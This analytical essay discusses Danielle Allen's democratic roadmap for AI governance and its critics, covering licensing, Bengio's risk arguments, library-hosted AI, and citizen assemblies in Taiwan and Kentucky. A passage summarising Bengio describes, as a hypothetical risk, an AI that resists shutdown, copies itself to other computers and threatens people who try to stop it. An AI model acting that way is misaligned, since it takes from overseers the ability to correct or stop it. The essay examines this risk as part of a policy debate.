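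The final task is to strengthen democratic steering capacity, the public's ability to direct technological change through its institutions. Allen and colleagues recommend non-partisan primaries and either ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, or approval voting, in which they can support several. A candidate who needs second-choice votes from a rival's supporters plausibly has less reason to flood them with AI-generated abuse, but Allen and colleagues cite no evidence that these systems have reduced such abuse, and they call for further study of electoral reforms. They also suggest that AI companies add members of the public to their boards or consult citizen assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a question.

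### Present harms and existential risk

Some writers on AI governance concentrate on present harms, such as biased software and surveillance, while others worry most about existential risk, the possible destruction of humanity. Allen and colleagues call the choice between them "a false dichotomy". They regard it as an organisational problem, which governments can solve by making existing agencies responsible for present harms and a new agency responsible for emergent capabilities.

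The roadmap is right that the two concerns are compatible. Biased bail software and an uncontrollable AI system can both be dangers, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Governments already employ both food inspectors and pandemic planners without having to choose between their views of disease.

But the two camps disagree about priorities as well as organisation. According to the podcast Obsolete's introduction to an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, people in AI ethics often argue for focusing on the immediate harms of existing systems. Allen and her colleagues lean the same way. They say that those who predict extreme risks "have taken cues from science fiction", and that their work tends to put unlikely and distant catastrophes first. Dividing up the tasks does not settle whether that description is correct, and how large the new agency should be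 depends on the answer.

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning. His *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published four months before Allen and Weyl's essay in the same journal, treats loss of control as a separate category of harm. He argues that it is hard to tell an AI system exactly what one wants, so a capable system may follow its instructions literally and still defeat their purpose. It may also acquire a goal of preserving itself, since staying in operation helps with almost any other goal. Such a system would resist being shut down, might copy itself to other computers, and could threaten people who tried to stop it.

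Allen and Weyl treat rule by machines as another form of singularity, and see little difference between a world under a small elite and one under self-propagating machines. This is reasonable as a judgement about freedom, because people would have no say in either world. It is less helpful for choosing a policy, because a perfectly democratic government could lose control of an AI system through a technical mistake, while a dictator could keep control of one. Bengio separated the two problems in a statement to the US Senate, saying that even if humanity avoids losing control, it will still have to act to prevent the concentration of power. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to AI. The first two roughly match collapse and singularity, but Allen and Weyl's scheme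 does not separate out the third.

Bengio told the Senate that developers of potentially catastrophic systems should have to demonstrate safety before full training as well as before deployment. The Roadmap requires evaluations during training, but its criteria for permission apply to deployment. Withholding permission at that stage may be too late if a system can escape control in the laboratory. The Roadmap's list of public goods that deserve research funding also omits methods for controlling advanced AI, which Bengio considers urgent.

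Budgets can also force a choice. Suppose the government has 40 engineers who can test advanced models. A welfare agency suspects its software is wrongly rejecting disabled applicants, and a laboratory wants a licence for a model that may be able to copy itself. Each investigation needs 30 engineers for three months. Assigning the cases to different agencies would still leave the government 20 engineers short, so someone with authority over both agencies must decide which case waits.

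Allen and colleagues would reply that the government should train more engineers, and some of their proposals, such as public computing power, would serve both purposes. But they give no budget and no rule for setting priorities until those engineers are trained. Bengio, by contrast, says that even the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe is unacceptable, which, taken literally, would justify unlimited spending. The two beliefs are compatible, but governments still have to choose what to fund first.

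### Who steers the regulator?

The Roadmap is a plan for sharing power, so its proposal to let a federal body decide who may build the most advanced AI needs some defence. Bengio himself warns that licensing and limits on open-source release could leave dangerous power with a few laboratories. Allen and Weyl gave a similar warning about regulation the month the Roadmap appeared. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. OpenAI's support does not make licensing a bad idea, but established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than newcomers.

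Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, was among the declared funders of the research, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the accounting firm EY and Harvard's Ash Center. The preprint's "Competing interests" section reads only "Not applicable". Some of the proposals, such as antitrust enforcement and public computing power, could go against Microsoft's interests, so the funding doesn't prove bias. But a company with a large stake in a leading laboratory could gain from licences that kept competitors out, and the preprint should have discussed this.

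Allen and colleagues see the danger in moving authority from companies to agencies. They write that the transfer succeeds only if the agencies are "accountable to and steered by a self-determining democratic public", and include the sixth task for this reason. Licensing could then be an improvement by Allen's standard. A company that alone decides when to release a powerful model has the kind of arbitrary power she objects to, and a regulator that must follow published criteria would have less of it. The proposed accord's treatment of open source can be defended similarly. It would still allow regulated release, and some control beforehand makes sense because release is irreversible.

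The principle is sound, but the proposals do too little to carry it out. A voter might think the regulator is about to license an unsafe laboratory. Ranked-choice voting gives her a slightly better chance of electing a representative who agrees with her, and that representative might one day question the head of the agency. The preprint does not propose giving her the right to see the laboratory's test results, object before the regulator grants the licence, or appeal afterwards. Glen Staszewski relies on public comment, but it would not fill this gap while organised interests dominate the process. A citizen assembly could help, but Allen and colleagues suggest assemblies for AI companies, not for the regulator.

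The plan also has a timing problem, because changing how Americans vote would take many years and the regulator could start issuing licences long before then. Allen's plan therefore risks centralising control first and sharing it later, much as the economists she criticises put growth first and promise redistribution later. Licensing can operate without public steering. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in August 2026 the administration finalised a framework for frontier models and declined to publish it.

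Other writers would divide authority more widely. *Society-oriented AI governance* warns that central regulators are slow and open to capture by industry, and recommends a federated system in which government and other stakeholders are equals. This would remove the bottleneck, but it could give companies the same standing as elected governments, which is hard to reconcile with political equality. Bengio proposes a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded, so that the failure of one laboratory or one democracy would not be fatal. His network is closer to polycentric governance, but it would keep much of its research secret, making it hard for the public to supervise.

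The preprint had relied heavily on the authority of President Joe Biden, who issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order set up coordinating councils, required companies with a certain amount of computing power to register with the Commerce Department, and directed the Energy Department to develop tests for AI models. Allen and her colleagues endorsed much of the order but complained that it overlooked risks to democratic stability. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, the month their article appeared in AI and Ethics.

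The revocation followed an election, so in one sense the public had a say in it. But the arrangement was not polycentric, since one president had created it and the next could cancel it alone. Congress could have given the councils and agencies their own powers by statute. Allen and colleagues wanted a licensing authority that went beyond the order and would probably have needed a statute anyway, but they did not ask Congress to pass one in their preprint.

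## From regulating AI to repairing democracy, 2025–2026

The Roadmap's proposals depended on a federal government that wanted to build new agencies for AI, but Donald Trump's second administration began closing agencies. Allen shifted her focus from what a regulator should do to who controls the government that would create one.

### Three visions in Paris

In February 2025 Allen spoke at a conference on AI and society at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, was then shutting federal agencies and laying off staff. According to the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing*, she described DOGE as putting one of three visions of technology into practice.

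She called that vision neoreaction, or extreme corporate libertarianism. Its followers divide people into the talented and the untalented, and treat success in technology and business as proof of talent. They want the talented to hold unchecked power and corporate states to replace nations. Anyone who believes this has good reason to destroy the institutions that restrain such leaders and replace those institutions with AI.

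Allen called the next vision "effective altruism" or "synthetic technocracy". In it, companies keep control of the technology, and the state supports people who lose their income to automation, perhaps through a universal basic income. People can still vote, but wealth buys influence and many citizens come to depend on welfare. She preferred plurality, the view of intelligence she had defended since 2021, and argued that it could also make government more responsive and efficient.

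Effective altruists would not recognise much of Allen's picture of their movement. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, defines effective altruism in "The Definition of Effective Altruism" (2019) as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the answer. The definition does not require corporate control or a basic income. Allen's picture is closer to Andrew Yang's and Sam Altman's earlier proposals for cash payments.

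But MacAskill also tentatively understands "the good" as everyone's wellbeing, counted impartially. On that view, a share in power matters only as far as it makes lives better. An effective altruist could therefore support democratic control of AI, but only while the evidence favoured it. Allen would not drop her support if the evidence changed, so she and effective altruists do disagree, even though she describes their movement poorly.

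### Utah's data law

In *Setting the 2025-26 Agenda for the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation* (September 2025), Allen asked for "exemplary policies" that share power. Her technology example was Utah's Digital Choice Act, which the Republican governor Spencer Cox had signed. She said it gives people ownership of their digital data and requires portability, so they can move it elsewhere, and interoperability, so rival services can work together. She compared such laws to turning an ocean liner by one degree, which in time takes it to a different place.

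Suppose a woman has ten years of photographs and 400 contacts on one social network, and the company changes its rules in a way she dislikes. Without portability and interoperability, she must accept the change or lose her photographs and contacts. With both, she can move to a rival and still reach her friends, so the company has less arbitrary power over her even if she never moves. But she gains no say in either network's rules, so the act protects her from domination without giving her a positive liberty.

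Allen's other example fits her theory better because it involves shared decision-making, although it is unrelated to AI. Under Maryland's ENOUGH Initiative, which the Democratic governor Wes Moore launched, parents, schools, health providers and safety officials form local councils that plan services for young people.

### Democracy before AI rules

In *Prof. Allen*, a 2026 interview for the European Center for Populism Studies, Gultasli asked Allen which reforms would let democracies regulate AI by constitutional principles. She replied that people who look for a specific rule to rein in technology companies are working "at the wrong level". She said the United States first needs to end corruption, by which she means the influence of money in politics, and restore voting rights. In her view, small groups have captured the country's institutions and make deals with technology companies, so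 nobody in power will apply good rules, even though they are easy to devise.

This rests on a view of how democracies decay. *Our Common Purpose* (Allen, Heintz and Liu, 2026) describes a vicious cycle in which unresponsive institutions discourage people from taking part, people then lose the habit of compromise, and the institutions get worse. If this is right, a new AI agency would fall into the same cycle as the rest of the government.

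Allen told Gultasli that Europe has done better, citing the GDPR (its data protection law) and the AI Act, which the Roadmap had criticised. She concluded that democracies can regulate AI and that the obstacle is American politics. Yet critics have complained for decades that voters have too little control over the European Union. If the EU can still write strong technology laws, effective regulation may need less democratic repair than she thinks.

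She also made proposals that could go ahead without electoral reform, including a new era of "trust-busting". She compares today's technology companies to the monopolies of the late nineteenth century, which antitrust policy broke up in the early twentieth, and she welcomes Europe's efforts to build competitors. Breaking up a company spreads power among more owners, though it doesn't give the public a say in their decisions.

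Another is a bill of rights "against the powers of AI". Allen thinks the rights in the first ten amendments to the US Constitution already apply, but that legal scholars need to spell out what they require under AI surveillance. For instance, police need a warrant to search a house, but it is unclear how much they may infer about its owner by using AI to analyse street camera footage. Most of these rights are negative liberties, the kind the Roadmap said existing AI rules already favoured. Some also protect political participation, since people who fear surveillance are less likely to organise.

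Her last proposal is to test whether new models and tools strengthen or weaken human judgement. She called this a hard question and did not say how to measure the answer. A benefits officer might decide 80 of every 100 claims correctly on her own and 90 with an AI adviser, but only 70 on her own after a year of relying on it. The office would make better decisions with the adviser, but the officer's own judgement would be worse. Allen's test would presumably count this against the adviser, though claimants might prefer to keep it. The test suits monitoring better than licensing, because a laboratory could not find before release a loss that takes a year to develop.

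### A defeat in Massachusetts

Allen told Gultasli that the speed of change worries her more than anything else about AI. Electoral reform is slow, as her own campaign in Massachusetts shows.

She had told Mounk she was "quite confident" that the state would return to energetic self-government, and she hoped other states would copy it. Her main measure, Question 3, would have put all candidates on one primary ballot and sent the top two to the general election, whatever their party. *Ballot Question 3 Seeks to End Single-Party Primaries* (Ruiz-Macias and Saneyoshi, 2026) reports that Allen had backed the idea since 2023. Her coalition spent more than $4.63 million, roughly ninety times what the opposing committees spent. If the measure had passed, voters would not have used the new ballot until 2028.

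In November 2026, Massachusetts voters rejected the reform Allen had led, with 61 percent voting against it, according to *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions* (Ruiz-Macias, 2026). Many opponents feared it would make it harder for grassroots candidates to win. The same voters supported other reforms. Over 56 percent approved election-day registration, and over 86 percent voted to open the records of the legislature and governor's office to the public.

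One defeat in one state doesn't refute her diagnosis, but it counts against putting off all AI policy until elections improve. Even if the measure had succeeded, five years would have passed between her first support for it and its first use.

Repairing democracy may not have to come strictly before regulating AI. Her own lab works from the premise, set out in the Ash Center's *Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation*, that democracy should be a standard for all public policy and not a separate policy area. Applied to AI, this would mean building public control into each new rule as officials write it. Officials could treat "democracy first" as a priority in this way, but it isn't workable as a timetable.

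### A library with its own AI

Allison Stanger starts from the technology and does not address the electoral system. The Ash Center lists her as a senior fellow of the Allen Lab, and she co-directed its GETTING-Plurality network until January 2026. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) argues that the design of AI systems now works like a constitution, because the same companies train the models, own the infrastructure and change the rules of access when they like. When Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public in April 2026 and offered it to about 50 partners, she thought the decision may well have been responsible but objected that one firm had made it alone.

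Her alternative consists of four promises. Under tiering, people would have to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and everything else would stay open. Privacy would let operators prove what software they are running without being able to read what users do with it. Federation would link many local stewards through open protocols, with no single company in charge. Portability would let people move their accumulated history with an AI system to another provider, as they now move a phone number. Stanger regards portability as the promise that turns the others into rights, so her position is close to the Utah law.

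Stanger's local unit is a "Kami", an idea she takes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford. It is named after the Japanese word for a spirit that belongs to a particular place. Stanger imagines a county historical society with a Kami that draws on a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident looking for her grandmother's farm gets an answer that cites the box and folder. If she finds a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The system runs under a fixed limit on computing power, and it shuts down after three years unless the society's board votes to renew it.

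Stanger wants public libraries to host many of these systems, since communities already govern and trust them. She estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million per institution, which philanthropy could pay. She estimates that a full federal system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Its yearly cost would be around 2 percent of the $700 billion that she expects the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2026. She offers the derivation of her cost estimates only on request.

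Her plan handles the problem of speed better than Allen's because its first stage needs no act of Congress. But it shares power over a smaller matter. A library board can decide how its Kami behaves and when to retire it, but at $10 million each the libraries would presumably adapt models someone else had trained. Somebody must also decide which capabilities belong in the dangerous tier, and a county board can't do that. This again raises the question of who steers the regulator, which the Roadmap left open.

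### Who holds power in Washington

According to Stanger, Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models. The National Security Agency selects the models by a classified process, and the order invites their developers to let federal officials try them early, for at most 30 days. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, saw the unpublished framework that followed in August.

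Early access could help the government find dangerous capabilities before criminals do, and some test methods may need to stay secret. But the order leaves power with a security agency and the companies it deals with. Citizens cannot tell what standard a model has met, let alone challenge it. The Roadmap had at least proposed that licences depend on set criteria.

The administration and AI companies then reached a voluntary accord in September 2026 that relies on outside auditors. Reuters reports that the administration has since set a date for bringing them in ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026).

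Outside auditors are better than companies checking themselves, but their power to restrain companies depends on who can dismiss them and who sees their findings. Stanger raised this problem in her September article, which criticised a July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of Wall Street brokers. She pointed to Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviewed the company's content decisions and eventually received more than $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the speech rules without consulting the board. AI companies could bypass voluntary auditors in the same way unless Congress gives the auditors a legal footing.

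Stanger's plan would give local boards real control, though only over local AI systems. Allen's plan would eventually give voters control over all AI systems through Congress, but until her reforms succeed, the companies and the executive branch will keep the power they have.

### 447 people and a text message

Both women assume that ordinary people can make sensible decisions about AI if someone asks them properly. Stanger's best evidence is an online assembly held in Taiwan on March 23, 2024. She presents it as a response to deepfake investment scams, but the participants discussed the broader question of how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information.

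Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs gives the organisers' own account in *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. From these the organisers chose a group that matched the population by age, gender and region, and 447 people attended. They met in 44 small groups, 12 of them for people who worked in the digital sector, on a platform that managed speaking time and encouraged quiet members to talk. They had a briefing booklet and two short videos, and each group sent questions to a panel of experts. Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, reports that 436 stayed to the end and completed surveys before and after the assembly.

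| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | 89% | +2.6 |
| Platforms should label posts that may contain it | 88.4% | −4.4 |
| Government should suspend AI systems that break the standards, pending review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms must disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms is the most interesting result. Before the discussion, 83 percent supported disclosure, but many of them changed their minds after hearing the arguments, a shift an ordinary opinion poll would have missed. When asked who should bear primary responsibility, 85.3 percent named the platforms and 86.2 percent named the government. Most participants must therefore have named both, so the assembly did not settle the question.

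The ministry's figures make it hard to believe Tang's claim that the 447 participants mirrored the population, including by education. About 88 percent had a college or graduate degree. Nearly 93 percent used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for 53.6 percent, the national share of workers who do. Fewer than one in a hundred people who received the message gave a valid reply, and random invitations cannot correct for who replies. Mounk's worry that participation favours the educated therefore applies even when participants are chosen by lottery.

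The effect on the law is also uncertain. Stanger writes that the government took up the assembly's concerns in anti-fraud legislation within months. The ministry says only that the assembly's opinions match a bill the cabinet had recently drafted, which would make advertising platforms disclose deepfakes. The citizens may have strengthened the case for the bill, but their agreement with it does not show that they shaped it.

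### A million votes in Kentucky

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, tried a more open method in early 2025. The county expects rapid growth and wanted to know what residents hoped for by 2050. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* describes the process. People posted short ideas on Polis, the platform Anthropic had used in its public consultation, and voted on one another's. A tool from Jigsaw, a Google unit, then used the Gemini model to group the ideas by theme and measure agreement.

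In 33 days, 7,890 residents responded 1,034,868 times, according to the public report *We Asked. You answered*. The respondents were only about 5 percent of the county's population, but that is far more than the fewer than 200 people who usually attend its in-person meetings, according to the National Association of Counties. County leaders found agreement on several large ideas, and the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* reports over 80 percent positive feedback on redeveloping the riverfront.

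The million votes were spread thinly across 3,940 ideas. The average participant voted on about 130 of them, or 3 percent, and the average idea drew about 260 votes. Bowling Green's residents voted yes, no or pass on the ideas but did not reason about them together. According to a commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not merely from adding up preferences. Taiwan's assembly tried to meet that standard.

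Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) includes the consultation in the history of its recommendations. Residents influenced the agenda but officials still made the decisions, so by the standard Allen applies to companies, this too was only consultation.

Consultations like these last only as long as officials want them. California has gone further. It already runs Engaged California, which the Ash Center calls the country's first state-run deliberation programme, and a 2026 law aims to make it permanent. Tyler Fisher, a fellow of the Allen Lab, wants cities to write citizen assemblies into their charters for a similar reason. Permanence would protect a programme from the next governor or mayor. To share power, the law would also have to require officials to act on what participants decide, or at least to answer them.

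### Flooding and forgetting

AI also makes participation easier to fake. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a ballot initiative for mass deportation, finds sympathetic voters, organises signature collection and fills online forums with posts from invented mothers and retired soldiers. The measure passes with 58 percent of the vote. Each step uses abilities that Altman expects AI to make cheap. The scenario matters for Allen's strategy because she relies on ballot measures to get around captured legislatures.

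Allen told Gultasli that AI will also help democratic movements, and that it changes the balance only if populists are the only ones using it. This is too optimistic when one side has far more money or fewer scruples. Altman's remedies include watermarks on AI-generated material, public-interest AI platforms and independent audits of algorithms.

Fake participants cannot easily join an assembly whose organisers pick telephone numbers at random and then check who attends. Bowling Green was more exposed because, as the Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* explained, any adult who lived, worked, played or stayed in the region could take part anonymously. Better proof of identity would help, and the Allen Lab has published a case study by Yen-Lin Huang on Taiwan's attempts to provide it without exposing private data. Even with random selection, organisers can steer an assembly, because they write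 the briefing booklet and choose the experts.

Automated summaries can lose minority views even when everyone is honest. Beth Simone Noveck, who has been developing a course for public officials with Allen and her Harvard colleagues, argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that every automated summary determines what an institution learns. She wants summaries to be faithful, preserve disagreement, link to the original comments and be open to challenge by the people they describe. She also wants officials to be able to show how the results affected a decision.

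In Bowling Green, people and software both did some of this cutting. Horowitz (2025), in an article also titled *BG 2050*, reported a week before the end that moderators had reduced about 5,500 statements to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing repetition. The AI tool then highlighted the most prominent ideas. Prominence is a reasonable guide to what a community wants, but a bad guide to what it knows. If 1,000 teachers had commented on classroom ventilation and only 30 had mentioned windows nailed shut, as in Allen's example from the pandemic, a summary of the five most common themes might well have omitted the nailed windows. Officials can test for this by adding a few such comments to a large batch and checking whether they appear in the summary.
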